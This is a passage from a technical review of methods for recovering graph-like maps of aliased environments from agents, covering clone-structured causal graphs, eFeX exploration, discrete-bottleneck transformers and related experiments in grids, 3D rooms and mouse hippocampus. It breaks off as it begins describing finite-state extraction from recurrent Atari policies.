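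In practice, planners usually use Monte Carlo tree search instead of trying every sequence. It mostly explores sequences that look promising, and a good estimate of future reward can allow a planner to look only a few steps ahead. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues still consider it vastly less efficient than planning on a graph. They add that a learned forward model may not be self-consistent. On the ring, for instance, an imagined step clockwise and back could leave the agent with different predictions from those it started with. Such models may also need a lot of training on the kinds of path the agent will later have to plan.

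### Discrete latents do not solve the problem

Some world models already contain discrete variables, which look more like graph nodes than a list of real numbers does. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 are agents that improve by practising inside a learned world model. Their standard latent has 32 variables with 32 possible classes each, which allows 32³², or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, combinations. Training does not require each place to have only one combination, so the flickering light could change the classes of some variables while the agent stood still.

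Besides these variables, Dreamer has a continuous recurrent vector that carries information from the past. What happens next depends on both, so two moments with the same 32 classes can have different futures. A graph whose nodes were defined only by the classes would merge these moments. Including the recurrent vector would keep them separate, but the nodes would again depend on a vector that never repeats and whose coordinates are arbitrary.

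IRIS, another world model, converts each image into tokens from a finite list and trains a transformer to predict the tokens that follow. Kim places IRIS near the end of the range where the latent stays faithful to the observation. Its tokens describe what is in the image, so places 1 and 3, which look the same, would get the same tokens. The transformer can tell them apart only by using earlier tokens, and it represents the result in continuous vectors.

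A network that had to choose a single code at each moment would come closer to having nodes, though if it were trained to predict only one step ahead, it could still give places 2 and 4 the same code. Researchers have also used probes to look for information in IRIS and DreamerV3, but reading a fact from a vector doesn't reveal the graph's edges.

### What vectors do better than graphs

Vectors have advantages over graphs, and some of the features that make them hard to read also make them useful. An ordinary graph of the building with ten switches needs 102,400 nodes. If the beliefs about the building's parts are independent, a vector can hold them in 109 dimensions, with 99 for the 100 places and one for each switch. Ehrlich and colleagues found the same kind of reduction for interacting automata, where the size of the representation grew in proportion to the number of automata instead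 of exponentially.

Shared structure can also help an agent learn. If a network learns where a corridor leads while all the switches are off, it can apply this to the other 1,023 settings, provided its vectors represent the corridor the same way in each. An agent that learns an ordinary graph has to discover the corridor's edges separately for every setting. A factored graph also avoids this, but a person or an algorithm has to find the factors first.

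A network that models a continuous world may not divide it into discrete states. For example, it can learn a smooth function that predicts how a pendulum's angle and speed change. Even if the extraction worked well, a graph extracted from such a network would be a cruder model than the network itself.

A vector with shared structure can still be readable. In the experiment with five processes, the network kept its beliefs about different processes in nearly perpendicular directions, so a reader could in principle extract five small graphs instead of one large one. But Shai and colleagues located those directions by varying one process while holding the other four fixed, which requires control over processes that are normally hidden. Aliasing may also make the separation less reliable. Ehrlich and colleagues found that it can break down when previously distinct outputs are merged, and the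 network may then need more dimensions to predict well.

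## Learning the graph directly from experience

If an agent's states are hard to identify in a latent vector, one solution is to build an agent whose latent states are explicit. George and colleagues do this with the clone-structured cognitive graph (CSCG), which later papers call a clone-structured causal graph. The method learns a graph in place of a latent vector, so we can't use it to extract knowledge from an already trained agent.

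### A fixed set of clones

Suppose an environment produces only the sequences A, C, E and B, C, D. A graph with one node for C would also allow A, C, D. Giving C two copies, one that follows A and one that follows B, prevents this. An older method called dynamic Markov coding makes such copies during learning, but it does so greedily, and the number of copies can grow out of control. George and colleagues instead set a maximum number of copies, or clones, for each observation before training starts.

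With three clones per colour, the six-place ring gets nine latent states. The emission table is fixed:

| Latent states | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R2, R3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B1, B2, B3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| G1, G2, G3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Training never changes this table. When the agent sees red, it must be in R1, R2 or R3, and only the transition table can narrow this down further. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues write the probability of a walk as a sum over all the clones that could have produced its observations:

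P(x₁ … x_N | a₁ … a_{N−1}) = sum over z₁ in C(x₁), …, z_N in C(x_N) of P(z₁) × P(z₂ | z₁, a₁) × … × P(z_N | z_{N−1}, a_{N−1})

Here x is an observation, a is an action, z is a latent state and C(x) is the set of clones of x. A walk with three observations has 9³ = 729 paths through the nine latent states, but only 3³ = 27 of them match the colours. The computation keeps one running total per clone, so it doesn't have to list those 27 paths. Updating the totals after each move takes 3 × 3 multiplications instead of 9 × 9. The time per step depends on the number of clones per colour, so adding more colours doesn't slow it down.

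### Filling in the transition table

The learning algorithm, expectation-maximisation (EM), starts from a random transition table and searches for one that makes the recorded walk more probable. In each round, it uses the current table to estimate which clones the agent passed through, then rebuilds the table from those estimates.

For example, suppose the agent is in G1, moves clockwise and sees red. In the current table, this move has a probability of 0.5 of leading to R1, 0.3 of leading to R2 and 0.2 of leading to R3. Suppose the rest of the walk has a probability of 0.9 if the agent is in R1, but only 0.1 if it is in R2 or R3. Multiplying gives 0.45, 0.03 and 0.02, and rescaling to sum to 1 gives 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04. The algorithm counts these as fractions of a move to each clone. It does the same for every move in the walk, adds up the fractions for each edge, and divides by the totals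 to get new probabilities. This strengthens the link from the clockwise move at green to R1. Over many rounds, R1 can become the clone for place 1, which leaves R2 and R3 free for places 3 and 5.

The starting table has to be random because identical clones would receive identical fractions in every round and never separate.

A round of EM never makes the walk less probable, but EM can still get stuck. Suppose the table gives every move into B2 and B3 a probability of zero. These moves then receive no fractions, so their probabilities stay at zero, and B1 must represent both place 2 and place 4. A clockwise move from B1 leads to place 3 or place 5 with equal probability. If the agent starts at green and moves clockwise four times, it will certainly see blue, but this graph gives blue a probability of 1/2. Adding a small constant to every count keeps every probability above zero, and George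 and colleagues found that it improved convergence.

EM tends to leave small probabilities on many edges. Viterbi decoding cleans this up by finding the single most probable path through the clones. After each move, it computes a score for every clone that matches the new observation,

best(z′) = max over z of best(z) × P(z′ | z, a)

and records which z gave the maximum. At the end of the walk, it takes the clone with the highest score and follows the records backwards. Counting the moves along this path gives a new transition table with exact zeros, and the researchers can repeat the decoding and counting a few times.

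On the ring, a successful run uses three red clones, two blue ones and one green one. The decoded path never visits the other blue clone or the other two green ones, so the graph omits them and has six nodes and twelve edges. Which clone stands for which place depends on the random start. A run may also split one place between two clones, but merging equivalent nodes can undo this. For the 48-place room described earlier, George and colleagues allocated 360 latent states, and the decoded path used exactly 48.

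Large uniform spaces are harder to map. When observations differed only near the walls, the method recovered the layout of a 6 by 8 room, but it couldn't distinguish a few places in the middle of a 9 by 11 room.

### The graph depends on the walk

A CSCG, like the network trained only on clockwise moves, has no direct evidence about actions the agent never tried, and adding clones won't supply the missing edges.

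Crossing every edge isn't always enough either. The agent that patrols the ring and turns round whenever it reaches green has crossed all twelve edges after one patrol in each direction. But in both directions it sees the colours in the order green, red, blue, red, blue, red. The true ring predicts the whole walk perfectly, but so does a graph in which both actions lead one step further along this sequence. To tell the two graphs apart, the agent would have to turn back early, for example at place 2, and find green again after only two moves.

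George and colleagues learned most of their maps from random walks, which often turn back. When they used fixed routes instead, the graph had several nodes for the same place. In one maze, the agent walked a figure of eight that passed through a shared corridor before turning left or right, and the learned graph had separate clones of the corridor for the two routes. In another test, the agent ran four laps of a track before it got a reward, and the graph had one clone per lap for each position. The separate clones help predict the reward, which comes only after the fourth lap, but someone who counted the nodes would think the track was four times its actual length.

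The original CSCG formula also favours such nodes because it includes the probability of each action, so a graph scores higher if it predicts what the agent will do. To predict every action of the patrol, a graph would need 12 nodes, one for each combination of place and direction. The earlier formula treats the actions as known, so six nodes are enough.

Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues (2022), in *Space is a latent sequence*, found a similar split when the agent's view depended on its heading. Their graph had four nodes for each place, one for each heading.

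The agent can also learn a single graph from separate walks. George and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps in each of two rooms that shared a 3 by 3 patch, and trained one graph on both recordings. The first room also contained a second patch that looked identical to the shared one. The graph joined the rooms at the shared patch and kept the look-alike patch separate, so the agent could plan routes it had never walked from one room to the other.

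Researchers could also train a CSCG on the recorded walks of another agent, such as one with a recurrent network. The resulting graph would describe the environment as that agent experienced it. But two agents that made the same walk would yield the same graph, even if only one of their networks had learned the layout.

### Exploring where the graph is uncertain

A random walk can take a very long time to cover a maze. eFeX (short for "efficient exploration"), an algorithm by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, instead chooses actions that should give the agent the most information about the graph.

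For each latent state and action, eFeX counts how often the agent reached each possible next state, and adds a small constant to every count (0.002 in the experiments). The resulting numbers b₁, b₂ and so on define a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a set of probabilities. The expected information gain from trying the action once more is

u = H(b/B) + sum over i of (bᵢ/B) ψ(bᵢ + 1) − ψ(B + 1)

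where B is the sum of the bᵢ, H is the entropy and ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm for large numbers. The entropy measures how unpredictable the next result is. The other terms subtract the unpredictability that would remain even if the agent knew the true probabilities.

With nine latent states, an action that the agent has never tried has a gain of about 2.17 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The gain falls to 0.09 after one try and to 0.04 after a second try with the same result. If an action has led 50 times to one place and 50 times to another, its next result is still unpredictable, but the gain is only about 0.006. An agent that looked for unpredictable results would keep trying this action, whereas eFeX moves on to other actions.

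The most informative action may be many steps away. So eFeX treats the gain as a reward and plans with value iteration, which repeatedly updates a value v for every latent state:

v(z) ← max over a of [(1 − γ) u(z, a) + γ × sum over z′ of P(z′ | z, a) v(z′)]

Here P is the average transition probability under the Dirichlet distribution. The researchers set the discount γ to 0.9999, so distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. The gains shrink as the agent learns, and the calculation assumes that they change slowly.

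In an aliased environment, the agent can't count its transitions directly, so after each move eFeX re-estimates the transition table with EM and Viterbi training, decodes the whole walk into a path through the clones, counts the moves on that path, and plans again. However, it treats the decoded path as certain. If the decoding confuses place 3 with place 5, the counts will be wrong, and the calculated gain won't reflect that risk.

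The researchers first tested eFeX without aliasing, on a chain of 50 states that all looked different. At each state, one action led forward and the other led back, with the two assigned at random. Each episode lasted 59 steps, so the agent had to choose correctly almost every time to reach the far end. MAX, an earlier method that also seeks information gain, needed 18 episodes to try every transition, including three for warm-up. eFeX needed a median of 11. When the researchers added a state at one end whose outcomes were as random as a coin toss, eFeX barely slowed down and its lead over MAX grew much larger. These results support the exploration rule, but recovering the graph of an unaliased chain is trivial once the agent has tried every transition.

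They then used grids, connected rooms and mazes with one distinct observation for every ten nodes. The agent returned to the same corner every 100 steps. To score a graph, they decoded long random walks and matched each recovered node to the true place where it occurred most often. Precision is the fraction of steps on which this match is correct. On the ring, the three-colour graph has a precision of 1/2, because the match is correct for every green step, half of the blue steps and a third of the red ones. The seven-node graph with two copies of place 3 has a precision of 1, because both copies match place 3. Merging places therefore lowers precision, but splitting them does not.

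In these environments, eFeX reached almost perfect precision. The random walk was much slower and made almost no further progress in the more complicated ones. In a harder maze, trying to walk through the boundary sent the agent back to the start 10% of the time. As this maze grew, the number of steps needed rose exponentially for the random walk and closer to linearly for eFeX. A random walk is a weak baseline, but most other exploration methods would have treated all places that look alike as the same place.

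### Images that never repeat

A CSCG needs a finite list of observations, but a camera rarely produces exactly the same image twice. Raju and colleagues convert continuous inputs into a finite list of codes before learning the graph. *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues, 2026) trains the image coder and the graph together.

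The gradCSCG model replaces EM with gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks. This is possible because the probability of a walk is made up of sums and products, so a program can calculate how a small change in any transition probability affects it. A network called a vector-quantised autoencoder assigns each image to the nearest of a few learned codes, and each code has its own clones. During joint training, the probability that an image belongs to each code replaces the 0s and 1s in the emission table. Errors in predicting the walk can then change how the network assigns images to codes.

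Training the two parts together can fail because the graph's loss grows with the length of the walk. On long walks, it overwhelms the image network's loss and the codes collapse. The researchers prevented this by averaging the graph's loss over the steps, increasing its weight gradually and penalising uneven use of the codes. They then froze the image network and fine-tuned the graph on definite codes.

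The gradCSCG experiments used four grid environments where each place had a digit. On each visit to a place, the agent saw a newly sampled image of that digit from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

| Environment | Places | Codes | Latent states | Purity | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 room with four digits | 16 | 4 | 21 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 × 5 corridors | 19 | 6 | 31 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
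| 6 × 6 room with a uniform interior | 36 | 10 | 57 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Two overlapping rooms | 87 | 10 | 151 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Purity is calculated much like eFeX's precision. Recall is the share of true connections between places that the graph contains. F1 combines recall with the share of the graph's connections that are real, and it is 1 only if both shares are 1.

The F1 values depend heavily on how the researchers read the graph. When they kept every connection with a probability above 0.01, only 16% to 44% of those connections were real. For the values in the table, they decoded a test walk and kept only connections that accounted for more than 0.2% of its steps, or 20 crossings in 10,000 steps. Any cutoff between about 0.1% and 0.5% kept all the true connections. But in a larger environment with rarely visited corners, such a cutoff could remove real connections.

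The model also relies on choices the researchers made before training. They fixed the number of clones, and in the room with the uniform interior they gave the repeated digit 20 clones and the border digits four each. Someone who didn't know the layout would have had no reason to choose those numbers. The image network could also use digit labels during its first phase of training, although Nikzad and colleagues describe this as optional. Before scoring the graph, they used the true locations to match latent states to places, so duplicate nodes didn't lower the recall or F1. All the environments were static two-dimensional grids with four actions.

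### Separate states in mice and in networks

George and colleagues proposed the CSCG as a model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) compared the CSCG with recordings from mice. They also trained other networks on the same task, which helps show whether networks that predict well form separate states without being designed to.

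Eleven mice ran along a virtual corridor and could get water at a near location on some trials and at a far location on others. A pattern on the wall early in the corridor indicated which one. Everything else looked the same on both kinds of trial, so the mice had to remember the pattern. The researchers recorded thousands of neurons in each mouse's hippocampus over days or weeks of training.

At first, look-alike parts of the corridor usually produced similar activity. As the mice learned, these patterns became nearly uncorrelated. On average, this happened first for the grey stretches at different positions, then for the stretch before the far reward, and finally for the stretch before the near reward. Activity at the two ends of the corridor stayed similar across the two kinds of trial. Predictive equivalence would also merge each end across trials, because a mouse at the start doesn't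 yet know which kind of trial it is on, and at the end the difference hardly matters. In a commentary on the study, *Emergence of orthogonal hippocampal representations during spatial learning*, Bingman (2025) notes that research since the 1990s has shown that these neurons respond to much more than an animal's position.

Sun and colleagues turned the corridor into a sequence of symbols for the models. The clone model had 100 clones per symbol and used no actions. They compared it with a transformer and several recurrent networks, including the LSTM, which has gates that control what it remembers.

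| Model | Separate activity for look-alike stretches after training | Same order of learning as the mice |
|---|---|---|
| Clone model | Yes | Yes, with some ways of coding the reward |
| Recurrent network with softmax units | Yes | No |
| Recurrent network with a local, timing-based learning rule | Yes | No |
| Recurrent network with ReLU or sigmoid units | No | Not applicable |
| LSTM | Only if training penalised correlation | Not applicable |
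| Transformer | No | Not applicable |

The LSTM, the transformer, and the networks with ReLU or sigmoid units predicted the next symbol very accurately, even though their activity for different latent states remained highly correlated. This is possible because the output layer uses only some directions in the latent vector. For example, the vectors (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1) have a correlation of about 0.985, but an output layer that uses only the third number can distinguish them perfectly. Separating them further wouldn't improve the network's predictions. Someone who grouped these vectors by similarity would probably merge the two states.

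Units in a softmax layer compete, so a few strong ones suppress the rest. The results suggest that design choices like this can produce separate states even in a network trained by ordinary gradient descent. The separation in the recorded activity therefore doesn't show that the brain uses a clone graph.

The clone model's final match with the mice also follows partly from the model's design. Its activity is a list of probabilities with one entry per clone, so if it is certain of two different states, the lists for those states don't overlap. The order of learning is a better test, but here the match depended on how the researchers coded the reward. The model matched the mice when the symbol for the reward location came before the symbol for water. With the water symbol first, the model often learned to separate the near stretch before the far one, the opposite of what the mice usually did.

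### What the method costs

The transition table grows with the square of the number of latent states. A 21 by 21 grid with one observation per ten places has 44 observations, and eFeX's setting of twice the true average gives each of them 20 clones. With the resulting 880 latent states and four actions, the full table has about 3.1 million entries. The building with 100 places and ten switches would need more than 10 billion entries per action. Most of these would be zero, and George and colleagues save memory by leaving out blocks for pairs of observations that never follow each other.

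Somebody also has to choose the number of clones. If there are too few, the graph merges different places. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues say that extra clones help learning, but they could set the number to twice the true average only because they knew the true graph. *Learning dynamic cognitive map with autonomous navigation* describes an alternative that expands its map as the agent explores. Nikzad and colleagues point out that it learns by counting discrete events, which makes it hard to train together with an image network.

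Even with enough clones, one run of EM may not find a good graph. For a maze of 16 connected rooms, George and colleagues used 40 clones per observation and 1,000 random restarts to get a model that predicted perfectly.

The agent's actions must come from a finite list. A robot arm can turn a joint by any angle, so someone would first have to divide its movements into fixed steps. Coarse steps would limit what the arm could do, while fine steps would add more edges to learn at every node.

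## Training a network with discrete codes and counting transitions

A clone graph stores what it learns in a transition table that grows with the square of the number of latent states. Dedieu and colleagues avoid this by training a transformer to predict observations while forcing it to summarise each moment with a code from a finite list. They call this network a transformer with discrete bottleneck (TDB). After training, the codes become the nodes of a graph, and counting the transitions between them gives the edges.

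### From a walk to a sequence of codes

The transformer reads a walk as a colour, an action, the next colour, the next action and so on. At each colour it outputs a vector y of 256 numbers. The bottleneck has a list of 1,000 vectors of the same length, d₁ to d₁₀₀₀, and replaces y with the nearest one:

code(y) = the k that minimises ‖y − d_k‖²

A small second network predicts the next colour from the chosen vector and the agent's next action. It receives nothing else about the past, so the vector has to contain whatever information about the past the prediction needs.

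Training adjusts the code list along with both networks. The loss adds two terms to the prediction error:

‖d − fixed(y)‖² + 0.25 × ‖fixed(d) − y‖²

Here d is the chosen vector, and "fixed" means training treats the vector in brackets as a constant. The first term moves the code towards the transformer's output, and the second moves the output towards the code.

The bottleneck selects a code before the transformer receives the next action. If the action came first, three codes would be enough for the six-place ring, one for each possible next colour. Instead, the code has to contain the correct predictions for both a clockwise and an anticlockwise move, so it describes the agent's situation and not just the next colour.

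### Counting transitions on the ring

Suppose somebody trains a TDB on the ring and records 30 random walks of 400 moves, each from a random place. The network might use code 512 at place 1 and code 38 at place 2. These numbers are arbitrary. It might also have codes for an agent that is still lost, like the uncertain belief states described earlier. For every code i, action j and next code k, the researchers count

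C(i, j, k) = the number of times that code k followed code i and action j

The walks contain 12,000 moves, and each of the ring's twelve edges gets about 1,000 of them. Part of the table could look like this:

| Code before | Action | Code after | Count | Edge in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (place 1) | Clockwise | 38 (place 2) | 1,020 | Yes |
| 38 (place 2) | Clockwise | 907 (place 3) | 985 | Yes |
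| 38 (place 2) | Anticlockwise | 512 (place 1) | 996 | Yes |
| 250 (place 2 or 4) | Clockwise | 661 (place 3 or 5) | 20 | No |
| 661 (place 3 or 5) | Clockwise | 74 (place 6) | 5 | No |
| 512 (place 1) | Clockwise | 133 (place 4) | 3 | No |

In the last row, the agent was at place 2 and the network chose the wrong code.

For each pair of codes, Dedieu and colleagues keep only the action with the highest count and draw an edge if that count is at least a tenth of the largest count in the whole table. If the largest count here is 1,020, the cutoff is 102, which leaves the ring's six nodes and twelve edges. To plan a route, they look up the nodes for the agent's current code and the goal's code and run a standard shortest-path program between them.

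The network supplies the nodes, but the edges come from moves the agent made. A move the agent never tried is missing from the graph, even if the network would have predicted its result correctly.

### One-step prediction creates false shortcuts

A network that predicts only the next colour can use the same code for places 2 and 4. Both are blue and have red on either side, so the correct prediction is red whatever the agent does next. (The loss doesn't even require the code to record the present colour. Place 6 also has red on both sides, so it could share the code too, but the example assumes that it has its own.)

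The merged node has edges to places 1, 3 and 5. If the agent is at place 1 and wants to go to place 4, the planner returns a single clockwise step. The real trip takes three moves in either direction, and after one step the agent is at place 2. It sees blue, as the network predicted, so it has no sign that the plan has failed. The merged node also affects trips to other places. For example, the graph contains two equally short routes from place 1 to place 5. The route through green is correct, but the one through the merged node actually ends at place 3.

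One of the two remedies Dedieu and colleagues tried was to train the network to predict the next three colours, given the next three actions. Two clockwise moves from place 2 lead to red and then blue, but from place 4 they lead to red and then green, so the network now needs different codes for the two places.

The other remedy is to predict the next code as well as the next colour. As in partition refinement, places 3 and 5 already have different codes, so if places 2 and 4 shared a code, the network could not predict which code follows a clockwise move. To keep the targets from shifting too quickly, they are taken from a second copy of the network, whose weights follow those of the first with a delay.

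Looking three steps ahead is not always enough to give different places different codes. If a room contained two identical patches of 7 by 7 places, an agent at the centre of either could not leave it in three moves, so the two centres could still share a code. Predicting the next code has no such fixed limit, because once two places have different codes, the places that lead to them need different codes too. But it can make training less reliable. In a later experiment with many rooms, two of the ten networks trained this way hardly learned to predict.

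### Results in rooms with four colours

The main experiment used ten rooms of 15 by 20 places with four colours and a 4 by 4 patch that appeared twice. The networks trained on 2,048 random walks, each with 400 observations. For each planning problem, the researchers took a new walk of the same length and looked for a short route from the agent's position at the 50th observation to its position 50 observations before the end. The agent had taken 300 moves between these positions, but the shortest route averaged about 11. They counted a problem as solved if the proposed route reached the goal and was shorter than the recorded one.

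A plain transformer and an LSTM had no graph, so the researchers used each network to simulate 100 random walks. They treated every point where the network predicted the goal's colour as a possible arrival. To check a possible arrival, from that point they replayed the last 50 recorded actions and compared the predicted colours with the recorded ones. For the transformer, this check raised the share of proposed routes that reached the goal from under 1% to 39%.

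| Network | Next colour correct | Better route found | Route length ÷ shortest | Graph edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 99.00% | 29.53% | 16.82 | No graph |
| LSTM | 98.85% | 31.97% | 16.81 | No graph |
| TDB, one step ahead | 98.94% | 6.61% | 1.00 | 0.532 |
| TDB, one step ahead and next code | 98.74% | 99.20% | 1.00 | 0.118 |
| TDB, three steps ahead | 99.06% | 99.55% | 1.00 | 0.124 |
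| TDB, three steps ahead, four bottlenecks | 99.00% | 96.59% | 1.00 | 0.186 |

The route lengths cover only solved problems. All six networks predicted about equally well, so the one-step graph's failure could not be foreseen from prediction accuracy. That graph did even worse than the rollouts. The solver returns a single route, which often passes through a false shortcut. Rollouts could propose several routes, and the researchers kept the shortest one that worked.

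Graph edit distance is the smallest number of nodes and edges that must be added or removed to turn one graph into another. The researchers divide it by the number of changes needed to build both graphs from nothing. A score of 0 means the graphs match. The ring has 18 nodes and edges in total, and the version with places 2 and 4 merged has 15. Turning one into the other takes seven changes, so the score is 7/(18 + 15), or about 0.21.

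A low distance doesn't guarantee good routes. In rooms with twelve colours, a one-step TDB with four bottlenecks had a distance of 0.033 but solved only 59% of the problems, while the network trained with three-step prediction had a distance of 0.160 and solved 99.75%. A few merged nodes add little to the distance but can provide shortcuts for many routes. The distances are approximate because the researchers stopped each calculation after 15 minutes.

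The experiments show how much a planner gains from a graph, but not that the plain transformer lacked the information to build one, since random rollouts are a weak way to plan. The tables also leave out clone graphs. Dedieu and colleagues estimate that the clone method's pass over a walk takes more computation than a transformer layer only when there are well over 320 clones per colour. A room with 300 places and four colours needs about 75, so the transformer's main advantage here is that it doesn't need a large transition table.

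When the researchers gave the solver a large penalty for entering places of a randomly chosen colour, the TDB still solved 99.55% of the problems without retraining, and the average route grew from 10.7 to 13.1 moves. Noise in the training data hurt planning more than prediction. With 30% of the training colours replaced at random, the three-step TDB still predicted 94% of colours correctly but solved only 58% of the planning problems, compared with 8% for the plain transformer.

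### Four bottlenecks in 3D rooms

In a second experiment, an agent moved through simulated 3D rooms, where it could step forward or turn 90 degrees left or right. It saw colour images, but the TDB accepts only categories, so the researchers first sorted the images into 128 clusters. The learned graphs had four nodes for each location, one for each direction the agent could face, as in Raju and colleagues' clone graph.

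A single bottleneck failed to train properly here. With three-step prediction, it predicted 59% of the next observations correctly, while four parallel bottlenecks predicted 99.79%. The graph from four bottlenecks solved 99.95% of the planning problems and had an edit distance of 0.017. In the flat rooms, using four bottlenecks roughly halved the training time but made planning slightly worse.

With four bottlenecks, each moment has four codes instead of one, but the four mostly carry the same information. Dedieu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict each code from the other three. Its accuracy was 85% in the flat rooms and 99% in the 3D rooms, compared with the 0.1% expected if the codes were independent. The codes therefore don't form the factored model described earlier, in which one code represents the place and others represent switches or doors. All four bottlenecks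 compress the same vector for the same predictions, so nothing in training encourages them to represent different things.

The researchers also tried reserving some of the codes for each observation, as a clone graph does. This let a single bottleneck solve the 3D rooms but had no other major benefit. It would also have prevented the network from reusing codes in rooms with different colours, and they wanted that reuse for their last experiment.

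The researchers trained networks on up to 10,000 small rooms and tested them in rooms with new combinations of colours. The best TDB built a graph from four walks in a new room, and planning with that graph solved 97% of the problems. But every room had the same hidden pattern, so two places that shared a colour in one room shared a colour in all of them. Success in new rooms also depended partly on how similar their colour arrangements were to those seen in training. Each colour had a number, and the network predicted its rank among the room's four colours. When the researchers kept certain ranks away from certain places during training, the network predicted 98% of ranks correctly in new rooms that followed this restriction, but only 57% in rooms that broke it once.

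### Codes for a lost agent

At the start of a walk, the agent can't know where it is. In the four-colour rooms, the three-step TDB's predictions were poor at first, but more than 99.5% were correct after 30 observations. Dedieu and colleagues found that many rare codes appeared early in the walks, while the agent was lost, and a smaller group of frequent codes appeared later, when its location was clear. The count threshold removes most of the rare codes, so the final graph describes the room rather than the agent's uncertainty.

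A planner still needs a starting node if the agent is lost. The researchers therefore assign each discarded code s to the retained code r whose transitions are most similar:

distance(r, s) = sum over all actions a and codes k of |P(k | r, a) − P(k | s, a)|

They estimate the probabilities from the counts. On the ring, code 661 means that the agent is at place 3 or place 5. Code 661 is at distance 3 from the codes for those two places and distance 4 from the codes for the other four, so the choice between place 3 and place 5 depends on chance differences in the counts. Code 250, which means place 2 or place 4, is at distance 4 from every retained code, so the rule provides no basis for choosing among them.

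If code 661 is assigned to place 3, an agent that is really at place 5 appears at place 3, and after one clockwise move it appears at place 6, on the opposite side of the ring. Such jumps between non-neighbouring nodes occurred in about 5% of moves around the 20th observation, and in under 1% after 100 observations. In one walk, the agent jumped five times in ten steps although the network predicted every colour correctly. The researchers attribute the jumps to how they merged and reassigned the codes, so a jump doesn't necessarily mean that the network itself has lost track of the agent.

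### Choosing the settings

As with clones, too few codes force a TDB to merge places, and the agent also needs some codes for when it is lost. But too many spare codes can make the individual counts too small. If places 1 and 2 each had four equally common codes, the 1,000 moves from place 1 to place 2 would be split among 16 entries of about 62 each. These are all below the cutoff of 102, so the edge would disappear and the planner would send the agent on a longer route.

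The threshold has a similar problem in places the agent seldom visits. Suppose the agent crosses 5,000 times in each direction between places 1 and 2. The cutoff becomes 500, which removes a real edge with 300 crossings. Random moves can also make the graph unreliable. In the earlier slippage example, a clockwise move carries the agent two places about a tenth as often as one place, so chance would determine which two-place edges survive. If the threshold is too low, wrong codes such as the one in the last row of the table add false shortcuts. According to Dedieu and colleagues, a lower threshold should remove the jumps but would make the graph less accurate. For a synthetic text dataset, they lowered the ratio from 0.1 to 0.001.

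Comparing each count only with the counts for other results of the same code and action would keep edges in rarely visited places. But it would also restore the lost agent's codes, because code 250 always leads clockwise to code 661, though it did so only 20 times. Nikzad and colleagues set their cutoff as a share of the walk's steps. This cutoff doesn't depend on the busiest edge, but it can still remove edges in rarely visited places.

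Merging needs a threshold only when there are several bottlenecks. With four, the researchers treat two sets of codes as the same node if they differ in at most one position, so (12, 5, 9, 40) and (12, 5, 9, 77) belong together. Requiring an exact match would leave more duplicate nodes, while allowing more differences could merge different places. Even the rule they used can merge different places if a chain of one-position differences links two very different sets. After drawing the edges, they also merge nodes that have the same neighbours. On a ring of four places with four different colours, opposite places have the same two neighbours, so this rule could merge them if it ignored colours and actions.

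Missing edges in the graph cause needless detours, and places wrongly merged into one node produce routes that fail when the agent follows them. If the agent's position on the graph jumps while its predictions remain correct, the error is probably in how codes are assigned to nodes.

### Later approaches

Nikzad and colleagues point out that a TDB's graph comes from a separate analysis after training, and that the transformer itself still computes with ordinary vectors. In their gradCSCG model, the map is the transition table, which is part of the network.

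*STRIPS-WM* (2026) builds a graph from images and records the transitions between discrete codes. Its encoder rounds each number in a short vector to one of a few levels, a method called finite scalar quantisation. Dedieu and colleagues had also tried this method but couldn't get it to work in the experiment with many rooms. To stop different situations from collapsing into one code, *STRIPS-WM* trains a network to infer the agent's action from the codes before and after it. However, each code depends only on the current image. This helps when images differ in irrelevant details, but all three red places on the ring would get the same code.

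In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a transformer, NextLat, to predict its own next latent vector from the present vector and the next token, without discrete codes. They prove that if this prediction and the next-token prediction are both perfect, the vector contains everything from the past that matters for predicting the future, as a belief state does. However, two histories with the same future can still have different vectors, and there are no codes whose transitions could be counted.

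On the simulated Manhattan taxi rides that Vafa and colleagues introduced, NextLat and an ordinary transformer both chose a legal next turn every time. When two different routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, NextLat gave identical continuations in 71% of cases and the ordinary transformer in 65%. Predicting the next vector made the network treat such routes alike more often, but it still treated one intersection as two different situations in 29% of cases.

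A graph can sometimes be built without discrete codes or retraining. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) takes a trained world model, encodes every fifth frame of its training recordings, and makes each resulting vector a node. Edges join consecutive frames and also connect each vector to up to ten near neighbours within a set distance. The planner uses nodes along the shortest path as intermediate goals. Each node is a recorded moment, so the same place can appear many times. If two places look alike and have similar vectors, an edge between them can create the same kind of false shortcut as a merged code.

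### The bottleneck has to be part of training

The TDB meets two of the three conditions in the 2023 claim, whose first author, Lázaro-Gredilla, also worked on this paper. Its graph represents the environment, and the environment is aliased. But the researchers built the network to produce codes and trained it to make those codes useful for prediction, so they did not extract the graph from an ordinary agent's latent vector. The network also learned only to predict observations on random walks, rather than to choose actions that earn a reward.

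Adding a bottleneck to an existing agent would require further training, which could change what the agent has learned. The graph would then describe the retrained agent. To study the original agent, researchers would have to keep its weights fixed and convert its vectors into codes after training, as others have done with recurrent agents.

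## Turning a trained recurrent policy into a finite-state machine

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) converts the vectors of recurrent agents already trained to play Atari games into codes. The result is a Moore machine whose states represent the contents of the agent's memory and whose outputs are its actions.

### Inserting bottlenecks into a trained network

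At each step, a recurrent policy turns the latest observation into a list of features f, updates its memory vector h, and picks an action:

new h = δ(f, h)

action = π(new h)

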